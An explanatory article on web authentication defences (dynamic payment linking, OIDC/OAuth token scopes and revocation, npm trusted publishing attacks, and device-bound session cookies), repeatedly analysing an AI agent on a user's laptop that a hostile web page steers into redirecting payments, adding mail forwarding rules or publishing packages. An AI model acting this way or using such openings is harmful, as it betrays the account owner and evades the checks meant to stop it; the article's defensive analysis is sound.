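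Setting max_age to zero for every sensitive action closes that gap, but the site still assumes that an owner who has proved their identity by logging in wants whatever the session has requested. If the agent requests the invitation when the owner expects to confirm a deletion, the login prompt may look the same for both.

### Tying an approval to one payment

Transaction confirmation shows the user the details of an action and makes the approval valid only for those details. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires it for many online payments in the EU, under the name dynamic linking. The regulation's second chapter sets four requirements. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to. Any change to either must invalidate the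 code.

Suppose the owner asks an agent to pay a plumber €480, but a web page steers the agent into entering a criminal's account number in the bank's payment form.

With an ordinary second factor, the bank sends a prompt to the owner's phone that says "Confirm it's you". The owner is expecting to pay a bill, so they approve it. The bank has correctly confirmed that the owner is present, but it sends €480 to the criminal.

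With transaction confirmation, the bank sends the payment details directly to the customer's phone, which shows the amount and the payee's account before asking for approval. An agent on the laptop can't change what the phone displays, so the customer can see that the account isn't the one they meant to pay and reject the payment.

The agent might instead enter the right account, wait for the owner's approval and then change the payee. The code prevents this even if the owner is inattentive. In one possible design, the phone and the bank share a secret key *k*, and the phone calculates the code as *f*(*k*, €480, plumber's account), where *f* is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. When the altered payment arrives, the bank calculates *f*(*k*, €480, criminal's account). The result doesn't match the phone's code, so the bank refuses the payment. If the code has six digits,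 the chance of an accidental match is about one in a million.

The cryptography protects a payment only after the owner has approved it, so a change made before then gets through unless the owner notices it. To check the account number shown on the phone, the owner needs a reliable one to compare it with. If the agent took the criminal's number from a forged invoice, the number on the phone will match that invoice. A number from an earlier payment to the plumber is much more reliable.

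The four requirements don't mention a separate device. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution and the payer's device doesn't have to calculate the code. A bank could therefore show the details on the laptop and ask for confirmation there. That would still bind the code to the payee, but an agent controlling the mouse might be able to approve its own payment. The separate screen is therefore an important part of the protection against agents.

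Some hardware makes full linking difficult. According to a question submitted to the EBA, certain hardware tokens accept only digits, but an IBAN (the international form of a bank account number) also contains letters, so these tokens can't calculate a code from the complete IBAN. If a token uses only some of the digits, the code would also work for any other account that shares them, although a criminal would have to control one of those accounts to exploit this.

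Large batches of payments are hard for the person approving them to check. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* explains that the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to the specified payees. It responds to a question about whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. If a business pays 40 suppliers at once, an agent could replace one supplier's account without changing the total, and a manager who saw only the total would have no reason to object.

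### When users stop reading

Frequent prompts may teach people to approve without reading. Some systems used to show a number on both the login screen and the phone, and ask the user to tap Approve if the two matched. NIST no longer accepts this method because it makes people more likely to approve without comparing the numbers. NIST cites "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker trying to log in sends repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop.

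NIST now requires the secret to pass between the two devices, for example by having the user type a number from the login screen into the phone. Picking the right number from a short list isn't enough, because the user could guess. NIST also recommends that sites limit how many push notifications they send between successful logins.

Constantly asking users to reauthenticate also encourages workarounds. NIST gives the example of caching the PIN or other secret that unlocks an authenticator. This is particularly risky on a laptop with an AI agent, since the agent may be able to use the stored PIN.

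This evidence shows that people approve requests carelessly and that attackers have exploited this, but it doesn't measure how quickly attention falls as the number of prompts rises. Anthropic's finding that users accept most of an agent's permission prompts is also ambiguous, because most of those prompts may be safe to approve. But if most prompts are safe, users could get into the habit of approving them without reading. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, a user who approves everything will be right the other 999 times.

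The objection is therefore strong against a site that asks for a login before every minor change, but weaker against an occasional prompt that names a payee and an amount, because the user has something to check and hasn't just dismissed many other prompts. A site can keep prompts rare by reserving them for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and changes to recovery details.

Typing a number works better against a distant attacker than against an agent on the laptop. The distant attacker sees the number on their own screen, so the owner doesn't know what to type. When the agent starts the request, the number appears on the owner's laptop, and the owner may assume it belongs to a request of their own. A bank can get the owner to check the payee more carefully by having them type part of the payee's account number into the phone or hardware token. This helps only if the owner takes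 the number from their own records. If they copy it from the payment form that the agent filled in, they will approve a payment to the criminal.

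## What OIDC and OAuth tokens permit, and how they are withdrawn

A session cookie usually lets its holder do whatever the site lets the user do, except for actions that need a fresh login. A token can be much narrower, because the server that issues it can restrict it to one service, a few kinds of action and a short period. Those restrictions still apply if a thief or an agent gets hold of the token, but they help much less if the thief or agent can also obtain a broader one.

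### The claims in two tokens

A claim is a named piece of information in a token, such as the user's identifier or the expiry time. Suppose the laptop's owner signed in to webmail with a passkey at 08:30. At 09:00 they use that account to log in to a code host and allow a separate program to read their mail and collect receipts for a tax return. The webmail company issues an ID token to the code host and an access token to the receipts program. Both example tokens are invented, with plain names and clock times instead of the web addresses and long numbers in real tokens.

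| Claim | ID token for the code host | Access token for the receipts program | What checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | webmail-login | webmail-login | Accepting a token from an untrusted issuer |
| sub (subject) | user-24817 | user-24817 | Confusing one user with another |
| aud (audience) | code-host | webmail-api | Using a token at a site or service it wasn't meant for |
| exp (expiry) | 09:10 | 10:00 | Using the token after that time |
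| scope | None | mail.read | Doing anything except reading mail |
| auth_time | 08:30 | 08:30 | Passing off an old login as a recent one |
| acr (class of login) | two-factor | two-factor | Passing off a weak login as a strong one |
| amr (login methods) | hwk, fpt | Not included | Passing off a password as, for example, a hardware key |

In the last row, "hwk" means a key held in hardware and "fpt" means a fingerprint. The subject is a fixed identifier because people can change their email addresses, and a provider may give an old address to someone else.

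The webmail company signs both tokens, so nobody can change mail.read to mail.send without invalidating the signature. OAuth doesn't require access tokens to have readable claims, though. An issuer can use a random string instead and let the service look up what it permits, which makes the token easier to withdraw.

These limits work only if the recipient checks them. Sakimura and colleagues require an ID token to include the relying party's identifier in aud, and they forbid the relying party to accept the token after it expires, with a few minutes' leeway for differences between clocks. The acr claim is optional, and the two sides have to agree on what its values mean. The exception is "0", which always means there is no confidence that the same person is there. The standard advises against using such a login to authorise access to anything of monetary value.

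An ID token's expiry doesn't limit how long the resulting session can last. The sample token in the standard lasts 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. In the example, the code host must accept its token by about 09:10, but the session it then opens could last two weeks.

### Identity scopes and API scopes

People often misread scopes because OIDC and OAuth use the word differently. Every OIDC login request includes the scope "openid". The relying party can add "profile" to request details such as the user's name and picture, or "email" to request their email address. These scopes select identity information.

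The receipts program's mail.read is an API scope, which sets what a program may do when it calls a service. Each service defines its own API scopes. A user who approves "email" during a login gives the site their email address but not permission to open their mailbox.

The openid, profile and email scopes limit what the code host can learn from the webmail company, but not what the owner, or someone using the owner's session, can do at the code host, which may include deleting every project. An administrator who sees that the code host requested only those scopes may underestimate what a thief could do with that login, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

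### What a thief gains from each credential

| Stolen credential | What it gives the thief | When it normally stops working |
|---|---|---|
| ID token | Personal details, and rarely access | Within minutes, for use in a login |
| Access token | The actions in its scope, at the service in its audience | At expiry, often within an hour or so |
| Refresh token | New access tokens within the original permission | When it expires or the issuer cancels it, which may take months |
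| Identity provider's session cookie | The user's account there, and new sessions at other sites | When the provider ends the session |

A thief can't normally log in to the code host with an old ID token. The code host can include a random value called a nonce in each login request and check that the ID token contains the same value, so a token from an earlier login won't match. Services also aren't supposed to accept an ID token as permission to call them, although some developers mistakenly allow it. Systems for automated jobs, however, accept OIDC tokens as credentials by design.

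The access token is more useful to a thief because it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. A thief with the receipts program's token can't send mail or add a forwarding rule, but can read everything in the mailbox until 10:00. At ten messages a second, the thief could read 36,000 messages in an hour.

A refresh token lets a program get a new access token when the old one expires after an hour. A program on a company's server normally has to authenticate itself with a secret as well as present the refresh token. A program on a laptop can't keep such a secret from other software there, so a stolen refresh token is often enough by itself, unless the issuer has bound it to a key. This applies to coding agents that store their own sign-ins on the laptop.

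### Why the identity provider's session is worth the most

With single sign-on, one login at an identity provider lets the user into many sites. It also works for a thief who has copied the provider's session cookie:

1. The thief opens the code host and chooses to log in with webmail.
2. The code host sends the thief's browser to the webmail company.
3. The webmail company receives the stolen cookie, finds a live session and returns an ID token for the owner.
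4. The code host opens a new session and gives the thief a cookie for it.

The owner may never see a prompt. OIDC includes a setting, prompt=none, that forbids the provider to display a login or consent page. Sites use it to check for an existing login without interrupting the user. The request fails if the user isn't already signed in or hasn't already given consent. If a site needs new consent, the thief can open the consent page and click Approve, because the provider treats the thief as the owner.

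The thief can repeat this at every site that accepts the webmail login. Sites that set a short maximum login age will refuse, but many don't set one. The receipts program's narrow scope doesn't limit the thief, who isn't using its token. With the webmail session, the thief can read and send mail and approve another program with broader permissions.

Somebody appears to have used a Claude session in a similar way. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) describes how Grant De Swardt, a British AI consultant, saw his usage rise from 45% to 55% of his allowance after he had stopped his Claude tasks. Anthropic told him that someone had used a compromised session key to create unauthorised OAuth tokens for Claude Code.

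A stolen session at an automation service can expose even more. Zapier, for example, connects a company's applications so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. According to Infobae, a stolen Zapier session gives the thief standing permission to use the connected email, customer records and file storage. The thief can set up a workflow that extracts data on a schedule without stealing another credential.

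Services that store many customers' tokens are also attractive targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Azure AD, Microsoft's login service for organisations. The tokens belonged to more than 40 corporate customers. The theft took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At that speed, a one-hour token lifetime seems less safe than it did when a person had to explore each system by hand.

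### Scope limits actions, not purposes

The owner let the receipts program read mail so that it could find receipts, but the program's token permits it to read any mail, including private letters and password-reset messages. If a hostile email steers an agent that holds the token into requesting a reset message, the request is within scope. The webmail service can check every claim in the token and find no reason to refuse. A claim naming the agent would help the service keep records, but the agent could still read the message.

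A narrow scope works best when the harmful action is of a different type from the useful one. A program that only needs to read mail shouldn't have permission to send it, and with mail.read it can't add the forwarding rule that the passkey didn't prevent in the earlier example. A service can narrow the scope further by offering access to a single folder. If the owner moves receipts there, the program doesn't need access to the rest of the mailbox.

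Payments allow more precise limits. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission to make one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee. If the owner wants to pay a plumber €480, those details describe the task almost completely. A task like "read whatever you need for my tax return" is harder to express as a precise permission.

Several narrow tokens can also give an agent broad permission when combined. An agent with one token to read mail and another to post on a forum can publish private mail, because each service checks only the token it receives. A browser agent can similarly carry text between sites.

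### Tokens for automated jobs

Programs also use OIDC tokens when no person is present. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects, such as testing new code or publishing a release. Each job follows instructions in a workflow file in the project's repository. Many of these jobs publish packages to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

A job used to need a long-lived npm token for this, and anyone who copied the token could publish too. A newer method, trusted publishing, replaces the stored token with one that the job obtains when it runs:

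1. The maintainer registers with npm the repository and workflow file that may publish the package.
2. When the job starts, it asks GitHub for an OIDC token. It can do so only if the workflow gives it the "id-token: write" permission.
3. GitHub signs a token with claims for the repository, the workflow file, the branch and the intended recipient.
4. npm checks the signature, audience and expiry, and compares the repository and workflow file with the registered ones.
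5. If they match, npm gives the job a short-lived credential for publishing.

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* recommends trusted publishing because it means projects no longer have to protect an API token in their build systems. PyPI, the Python registry, pioneered the method in April 2023, and npm adopted it in July 2025.

No one has to touch a security key during this exchange, because the job may run unattended. The token describes the job rather than a person's login, so npm can't check when or how anyone signed in (the auth_time and amr claims). Anyone who can change the job can therefore influence what it publishes. GitHub may have required a second factor when the owner signed in, but an agent working in that signed-in account is already past that check.

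An agent with permission to change a repository might thus publish a package by altering the workflow, or code that the workflow runs, without seeing an npm password or a stored token. InfoQ (2026) reports a warning from developers that a compromised workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to the repository. Some projects use the same kind of token to log their jobs in to cloud services, where the agent could also do whatever the job is allowed to do.

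An attack on Red Hat's packages on 1 June 2026 depended on which claims npm checked. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the attackers compromised a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add code to several repositories without review. They then ran jobs that requested OIDC tokens and published malicious packages. Unit 42 counted at least 32 affected packages, whose malicious versions had about 80,000 downloads a week in total.

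*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm accepted the releases because it trusted a workflow file with the registered name on any branch, or separate line of development, in the repository. The attackers put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and never touched the main branch, which Red Hat had protected against unreviewed changes. Proulx points out that nobody checked the signed record attached to each package, which correctly listed the temporary branch.

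A stricter check could have stopped this. npm also lets maintainers require a named GitHub "environment", and GitHub can restrict that environment to the main branch or make a person approve each job that uses it.

Checking more claims doesn't help if the attacker gets inside the genuine job. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack's JavaScript libraries within six minutes. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that they hadn't modified the publishing workflow. They took the token from the genuine job as it ran, so the token's claims about the repository and workflow were true. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) adds that the whole team used two-factor authentication, which didn't stop the attack.

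Maintainers can reduce this risk by keeping the publishing job small and separate from jobs that run outsiders' code. In *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)*, the developer hari7261 (2026) recommends denying the token permission by default and granting it only for publishing. With npm's staged publishing, a person must again approve a release before it becomes available. This check matters most for projects where agents write and merge much of the code.

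Trusted publishing also adds little protection if the old token remains valid. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the maintainers of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, had set up OIDC publishing but still had a long-lived token, which attackers used to publish malicious versions. Maintainers should delete the old token when they switch to trusted publishing.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

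Expiry is the simplest way to withdraw a token, because it needs no message between servers. The service compares the token's expiry time (exp) with its own clock and refuses the token once that time has passed.

Refresh tokens last longer, so many authorization servers replace them at each use, which is called rotation. Suppose the receipts program holds a refresh token, R1, and malware copies it. If the program renews first, the server gives it a new token, R2, and marks R1 as used. When the thief later presents R1, the server detects the reuse. It can't distinguish the program from the thief, so it cancels R2, and the owner has to approve the program again.

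If the thief renews first, the thief gets R2, and the server detects the theft only when the owner's program presents R1. If the owner closes the laptop at 18:00 on Friday and opens it at 09:00 on Monday, the thief can keep renewing for up to 63 hours. If the owner has stopped using the program, the server may never receive R1 again.

Rotation can also raise false alarms. If a program loses its connection after the server issues R2 but before the reply arrives, it may try R1 again. To allow for this, some servers accept R1 for a few more seconds, during which a thief could also use it.

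Revocation means cancelling a token before it expires. An OAuth standard lets a program ask the authorization server to revoke a token, for instance when the user disconnects the program. Users can often revoke access on a page of connected applications, and an employer can revoke an employee's tokens after a theft. Revoking a refresh token stops renewals immediately, but an access token already issued may keep working.

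Logging out of webmail doesn't by itself end the separate session at the code host. Under OpenID's Back-Channel Logout specification, the identity provider sends a signed message directly to each relying party's server, which then ends its own session with the user. The message doesn't pass through the user's browser, so this works even when the laptop is off, but only at relying parties that support the specification. It doesn't necessarily cancel access tokens that programs hold.

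### A revoked user with a valid token

Suppose a company ends a contractor's access at 09:10, but an agent on the contractor's laptop still holds an access token for the company's file service.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The identity provider issues a signed access token | The token is valid until 10:00 |
| 09:10 | The company disables the account and revokes its refresh token | The provider refuses new logins and renewals |
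| 09:12 | The agent requests a file | The file service finds a valid signature, audience, scope and expiry, and sends the file |
| 09:59 | The agent requests another file | The file service sends it |
| 10:00 | The agent requests a third file | The file service refuses the expired token |
| 10:01 | The agent tries to renew the token | The provider refuses |

The contractor's access has lasted 50 minutes longer than the company intended. The file service followed its rules by checking the signature with the provider's public key. That check doesn't require contacting the provider, so the service didn't detect the revocation.

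The file service could instead check the token with the provider at every request. It would then refuse the agent at 09:12, but if 10,000 programs each made one request a second, the provider would have to handle 10,000 checks a second. The file service could reduce the load by remembering each result for five minutes, but a withdrawn token could then keep working for up to five minutes.

The company could also use shorter-lived tokens. If it revokes access at a random moment, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a five-minute token has 2.5 minutes. With 10,000 programs running continuously, one-hour tokens require about three renewals a second and five-minute tokens about 33. That is a modest load for most large providers, but the file service will fail sooner if the provider goes offline.

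The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) lets the provider notify other services of a change while tokens are still valid. The file service first subscribes to the provider's signals. When the company disables the account at 09:10, the provider sends a signed "session revoked" event that identifies the user or session. The file service can then end its own session for the contractor and reject any token issued before the event. If the message takes five seconds to arrive and the service acts at once, the agent loses access at 09:10:05.

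CAEP also has events for a changed credential and for a device that no longer meets the company's security rules. An employer could use the second to cut off a laptop after finding malware on it. But the receiving service decides how to respond, so sending an event doesn't guarantee that access ends. When an infostealer copies a cookie, the provider may also have no event to send until somebody notices the theft, because the account, the password and often the device's reported condition stay the same.

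### Anthropic's forced sign-outs

Anthropic noticed such thefts by their effects on customers' accounts, which led to the forced sign-outs of August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of the company's email to customers. Anthropic named five malware families on Windows and one that had affected a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets didn't appear to be involved.

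The email explains the remedy: "Signing you out cancels that session everywhere, so the stolen copy stops working." Anthropic could do this quickly because it both issues and checks Claude's sessions, so it had no other company to notify. Customers had to log in again on all their devices, and Anthropic warned that it might sign them out again if it saw similar signs.

Ending a browser session isn't enough if a thief has already used it to create tokens. Infobae's *Hackers ponen en la mira a suscriptores de Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cancelled De Swardt's active sessions and the associated Claude Code tokens. A customer who acts alone has to cancel both. Anthropic's help page says that logging out of all devices covers browsers, phones and desktop applications, but it gives separate instructions for removing Claude Code tokens.

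How the thief got into De Swardt's account remains uncertain. De Swardt disputes that anyone compromised his computer. Сизов (2026) reports in *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників* that Anthropic told De Swardt the evidence fitted either stolen session data or an account connected to an outside service, and that it couldn't tell which. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong but didn't give him the itemised usage he had asked for, which might have helped him find the cause. Withdrawing access on suspicion can also harm the rightful owner. Anthropic suspended De Swardt's paid account, and he said this harmed his business because he relies on agents for much of his work.

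According to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, Anthropic also advised customers to give their email account a new password and two-factor authentication after removing the malware.

The email account matters because customers log in to Claude either with Google or through a link sent by email. An infostealer that took the Claude cookie may have taken the Google cookie too. The thief could then use single sign-on to open a new Claude session from another machine, even after the owner had cleaned the laptop. Some services leave existing sessions open when the password changes, so the owner should also end all sessions at the email provider.

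Infobae recommends scanning the computer first, then closing sessions, changing passwords, and revoking keys and connected applications. An owner with a clean phone can do better by using it to sign out everywhere immediately, so that stolen copies of the session stop working, and again once the laptop is clean. Switching the laptop off first is safer, because the malware from the TanStack attack punishes victims who revoke a stolen token, according to Security Boulevard.

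API keys are easy to forget in this process because they often have no expiry date and don't depend on a login session. Okta describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen key. In another case, Anthropic found that attackers had used a victim's AI key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

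## Binding a browser session to a device

A company can cancel a stolen session only after somebody notices the theft. Session binding aims to make the stolen copy fail even if the theft goes unnoticed. The site accepts the session only from a browser that can sign with a private key kept on one device. Browser developers abandoned an earlier standard for this, called Token Binding, and are now on their second attempt.

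### Token Binding

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to https sites. Popov, Nystroem and colleagues (2018), in *The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0*, tied cookies and tokens to a key that the browser used on those connections:

1. The browser makes a key pair for each site and gives the site the public key.
2. On every TLS connection to the site, the browser signs a value derived from that connection.
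3. When the site issues a cookie, it links the cookie to the public key.
4. When the cookie comes back, the site checks that the current connection uses the same key, and rejects the cookie if it doesn't.

A thief who copied only the cookie would fail at step 4. Recording one of the browser's signatures wouldn't help, because the thief's connection would need a different signature.

Chrome's developers decided to remove their version in August 2018, two months before the standard came out. It had spent more than two years behind an experimental setting, and fewer than 0.01% of HTTPS requests had tried to use it. In *Intent to Remove*, Harper (2018) said the main reasons were that it seemed to add little security, would take a lot of work to maintain and might break websites. He also said that malware on the user's device was outside Chrome's threat model, the set of attacks the browser tries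 to resist. That left hostile scripts and rogue browser extensions as the likely means of theft, and he thought other measures dealt with those better.

Many engineers who worked on login systems objected. One from Ping Identity pointed out that ordinary users had no reason to turn on a hidden setting, so low use was poor evidence of low demand. Harper agreed with that point but kept to the decision. Google has since changed its mind about malware, which is the main threat its new protocol addresses.

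Chrome's first version of Token Binding wouldn't have stopped malware. *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a post on the blog text/plain by a former product manager for networking in Microsoft's Edge browser, explains that Chrome kept the key in an ordinary file beside the cookie database, so malware could take both. The obvious alternative was to keep the key in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign with a key without releasing it. But some TPMs were so slow that a page might take dozens of seconds to load.

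Microsoft later restored Token Binding in Edge, with the keys in a protected area of Windows, but only for sites that an administrator had listed. It didn't work with proxies that decrypt a company's traffic to inspect it, because the site's TLS connection is then with the proxy, not the browser. According to the blog text/plain, such proxies are most common in the highly regulated companies that most wanted binding. Edge removed the feature in version 130.

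### How DBSC works

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) avoids several of these problems. In a 2023 presentation to a W3C group, two of its designers at Google explained that a TLS connection often ends at equipment far from the software that manages logins, and that a browser couldn't sign every request because TPMs can be slow. DBSC therefore sends its signatures in ordinary web requests, and only every few minutes. Between signatures, the browser uses an ordinary, short-lived cookie.

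Suppose the laptop's owner logs in to a webmail site at 09:00. The site would normally set a cookie that lasts 30 days, but with DBSC it uses one that lasts ten minutes. Both lifetimes come from a guide for developers by Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. The steps below follow the W3C draft:

1. The site checks the owner's passkey and replies with a login cookie. The reply also has a Secure-Session-Registration header, which gives an address for registering a key and can include a challenge, a random value for the browser to sign.
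2. The browser has the TPM create a new key pair for this session. Other programs can't copy the private key off the laptop.
3. The browser sends the public key to the registration address in a signed message, which also contains the challenge, the address and the time.
4. The site checks the signature and stores the public key with the session. It replaces the login cookie with the ten-minute cookie and gives the browser an address for refreshing it.
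5. The browser attaches the ten-minute cookie to its requests in the usual way.
6. When the owner opens an email after the cookie has expired, the browser holds that request and sends the session's identifier to the refresh address.
7. The site answers with a new challenge.
8. The browser has the TPM sign the challenge and sends the result to the site.
9. The site checks the signature with the stored public key and issues a new ten-minute cookie. The browser then sends the request it was holding.

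The browser can refresh the cookie in the background shortly before it expires, so the owner rarely has to wait. The site can also supply the next challenge in advance, which removes one exchange from the refresh. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, reports that users of his company's website-security service saw no prompt and didn't have to enrol, and he doubts that any of them noticed the change.

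In DBSC, the TPM only signs with a key that never leaves it. It can't determine who initiated the request. Unlike a passkey, a DBSC key has to sign without a prompt, or the owner would see one every ten minutes. W3C gives this difference as one reason for not building DBSC on passkeys.

Sites must choose how long the cookie lasts. Helme suggests three to five minutes at most, which gives a thief less time than Rubery's ten minutes but requires more signatures. If the owner uses one site continuously for eight hours, a ten-minute cookie needs about 48 signatures and a three-minute cookie about 160. Other programs on the laptop use the same TPM, and Rubery warns that too many refreshes may exceed the TPM's rate limits.

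Holding requests at step 6 can delay a page, but it lets the rest of the site keep checking cookies as before. W3C's technical reviewers objected to letting the browser decide when to refresh. They predicted that a design tailored to early partners would be easy to adopt but hard to adapt later, as one of them explained in the discussion under *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), Google's notice that it planned to release DBSC. A Google engineer replied that when one login system serves many applications with different owners, changing all of them isn't feasible. Few sites adopted Token Binding, so Google had good reason to put easy adoption first.

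### A cookie copied at minute three

Suppose malware copies the owner's cookie at 09:03, sends it to a thief and deletes itself. The thief uses the cookie immediately, and nobody notices. Assume that the site rejects the bound cookie after ten minutes. The site must enforce this limit itself because a cookie's expiry date is only an instruction to the browser, which a thief can ignore.

The last column replaces the thief with an AI agent that stays in the owner's signed-in browser and acts without permission.

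| Time | Thief with an ordinary 30-day cookie | Thief with a copied DBSC cookie | Agent in the DBSC session on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:03 | Has access | Has access | Has access |
| 09:11 | Has access | Refused, because the thief can't sign the challenge | Has access, because the browser has refreshed the cookie |
| 17:00 | Has access | Refused | Has access |
| 29 days later | Has access | Refused | Has access if the site has kept renewing the session |

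The ordinary cookie gives the thief 43,197 minutes of access and the bound cookie gives seven, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

In seven minutes, the thief could still read 4,200 emails at ten messages a second. The thief could also add a forwarding rule, or approve a program whose own access token keeps working after the cookie expires. The service could prevent those two changes by asking for the passkey again first.

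A site can also demand a new signature without prompting the owner. The designers' presentation to W3C suggested expiring the cookie early, so that the browser has to refresh it before its next request. If a site did this whenever someone opened the forwarding settings, the thief couldn't go any further. Token Binding left a thief no time to use a stolen cookie, because the site checked the key on every connection. DBSC gives up that advantage so that sites can deploy it more easily.

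None of this stops the agent in the last column. When it opens a message at 09:11, the browser finds that the cookie has expired, gets a signature from the TPM and receives a new cookie. The agent doesn't have to handle DBSC itself. If the site requires an extra signature before showing the forwarding settings, the browser supplies that too. The signatures are valid even when a web page is steering the agent, because they show only that the request comes from the right device.

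A program outside the browser has to do a little more to keep access. If a coding agent copies the cookie into a script on the same laptop, the script loses access when the cookie expires. The agent could then copy the new cookie or get its own signature. W3C expects that any program running as the user will probably be able to get a signature. Malware that stays on the laptop could likewise send a thief each new cookie. The attacker could also run a hidden browser on the victim's computer, using it as a "sock puppet", as text/plain said of Token Binding. Binding therefore ends the thief's access soon after the malware is gone, but not while it is running.

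DBSC does restrict an agent whose tools run on a company's servers. If the agent sends the owner's cookie there, the copy expires within ten minutes, even if the owner approved the transfer. To use a hosted browser, the owner would have to log in there separately. That is less convenient than copying a session, but the owner can then end the hosted session without signing out of the laptop.

### What a valid signature leaves open

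According to the W3C draft, DBSC isn't meant to prevent an attacker's continued access from the owner's device. It also isn't meant to prevent attacks in which someone has replaced the browser, or injected code into it, by the time the session registers its key. The attacker can then register a key that isn't in a TPM, or is in a TPM they control, and keep using the session after leaving the device.

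Malware that arrives after the owner has logged in can't take that session's key off the device, but malware already there at login may be able to register its own key. Ackerman and colleagues note that malware can wait for a user to log in to new accounts. Ending every session after cleaning an infected laptop is therefore important, even on sites that use DBSC.

The site has no good way to detect a false key. Some security hardware can provide attestation, a signed statement about the device that holds a key, but DBSC doesn't send it to the site. Ackerman and colleagues explain that the designers left attestation out to stop sites from using DBSC to track people. For the same reason, the browser makes a new key for every session, so a site can't use the keys to link two sessions to one laptop.

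According to W3C, DBSC also doesn't aim to guarantee which device a session is on or what state the device is in. A valid signature can come from a laptop that is infected with malware or hasn't had a security update in years. An employer that wants these guarantees needs a separate check. Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) recommends combining DBSC with context-aware access, Google's system for setting conditions on who can use a company's applications.

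Google is also working on a way to bind a session to a key that the site already trusts, such as one in a hardware security key. This would prevent malware present at login from substituting its own key, but the malware might still be able to use the trusted key while it remained on the device.

### Is local misuse easier to detect?

The designers argue that attackers are easier to detect when they have to act on the device. This argument is strong when applied to the trade in stolen cookies. If the cookies in the batch Okta analysed had been bound and lasted ten minutes, most would have been useless before anyone downloaded the file. A buyer would need malware still running on each victim's machine, where antivirus software might find it. Google says in its Chromestatus notice that it wants to disrupt this trade and force it to adapt.

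Local misuse is easier to detect only for someone who can inspect the laptop, and it may be harder for the website to detect. Popov and colleagues warned that if malware in the browser reuses a bound token, this "may be undetectable to a server". If a thief used a stolen token on another machine, the site might notice a new address or browser.

The argument is weak for an agent that the owner installed, because security software looks for programs that shouldn't be there or that behave in ways legitimate programs don't. Suppose the owner asks the agent to summarise that morning's email, and the agent also adds a forwarding rule. Monitoring software on the laptop might record that the agent opened the settings page, but it would have to compare that action with the owner's request to detect a problem.

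Google Workspace administrators can view a log of DBSC events, which might show a failed attempt to use a session on another device. The log doesn't help detect an agent that adds a forwarding rule from the owner's browser, because that doesn't cause such a failure. The owner may eventually notice the rule, with or without DBSC.

### The single sign-on gap

A relying party that uses DBSC for its own sessions could still be exposed through its identity provider. Suppose the owner uses the webmail account to log in to a code host, and both sites use DBSC. Malware gets onto the laptop for a few minutes while the webmail session is open. It starts a new login at the code host, and the webmail company approves it without asking for the passkey because the owner is already signed in. The code host then asks for a key, and the malware registers one it made itself.

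The malware can now send that key to a thief, who can keep refreshing the code host session from another machine. The owner's existing sessions are still bound to the laptop, but this new session isn't. A few minutes of access to the laptop could therefore give the thief weeks of access to the code host.

W3C proposes closing this gap by making both sessions use the same key:

1. The owner logs in to webmail before the malware arrives, and the browser registers a key in the TPM.
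2. When the owner later logs in to the code host, the webmail company gives the code host the identifier of the webmail session and a fingerprint of its public key.
3. The code host includes both in its registration header, along with the webmail company's address.
4. The browser checks that it has the matching webmail session and key, and that each site has published a file naming the other.
5. The browser registers the code host session with the webmail key. The code host rejects any other key.

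Malware that offered its own key would now fail at step 5. While it was on the laptop, it could still log in to the code host with the shared key, but it couldn't copy that key off the laptop. An agent in the owner's browser could still choose "log in with webmail", and the browser would use the right key.

The proposal works only if the user logged in to webmail before the infection. It also raises a privacy problem, since sites that share a key could use it to recognise the same person. Under the draft, a relying party can therefore name only one provider, and browsers are to limit how many sites a provider can list.

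These limits suit a company with a few sites of its own, such as example.com and example.co.uk in the draft. They are less well suited to a webmail company that handles logins for thousands of unrelated sites. If the code host accepts logins from both the webmail company and employers' own systems, it can share a key with only one of them.

In October 2025, Chrome began testing the shared keys from the W3C draft for sites that share a login system. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed single sign-on, particularly for company logins, among the areas under development. An employer with a known list of applications could probably work within the limits.

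In single sign-on with Token Binding, the browser proved to the identity provider that it held the key it used with the relying party, and the provider tied its token to that key. This protected the token on its way to the relying party. But malware that could temporarily use the provider's session could probably still have offered its own key, an attack that DBSC's shared key is meant to prevent.

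### When the browser can't sign

Some computers have no secure hardware that the browser can use, and some browsers don't support DBSC. In either case, the browser doesn't register a key, and the owner keeps the ordinary cookie from step 1. Nobody loses access, but a thief who copies that cookie can use it for the full 30 days.

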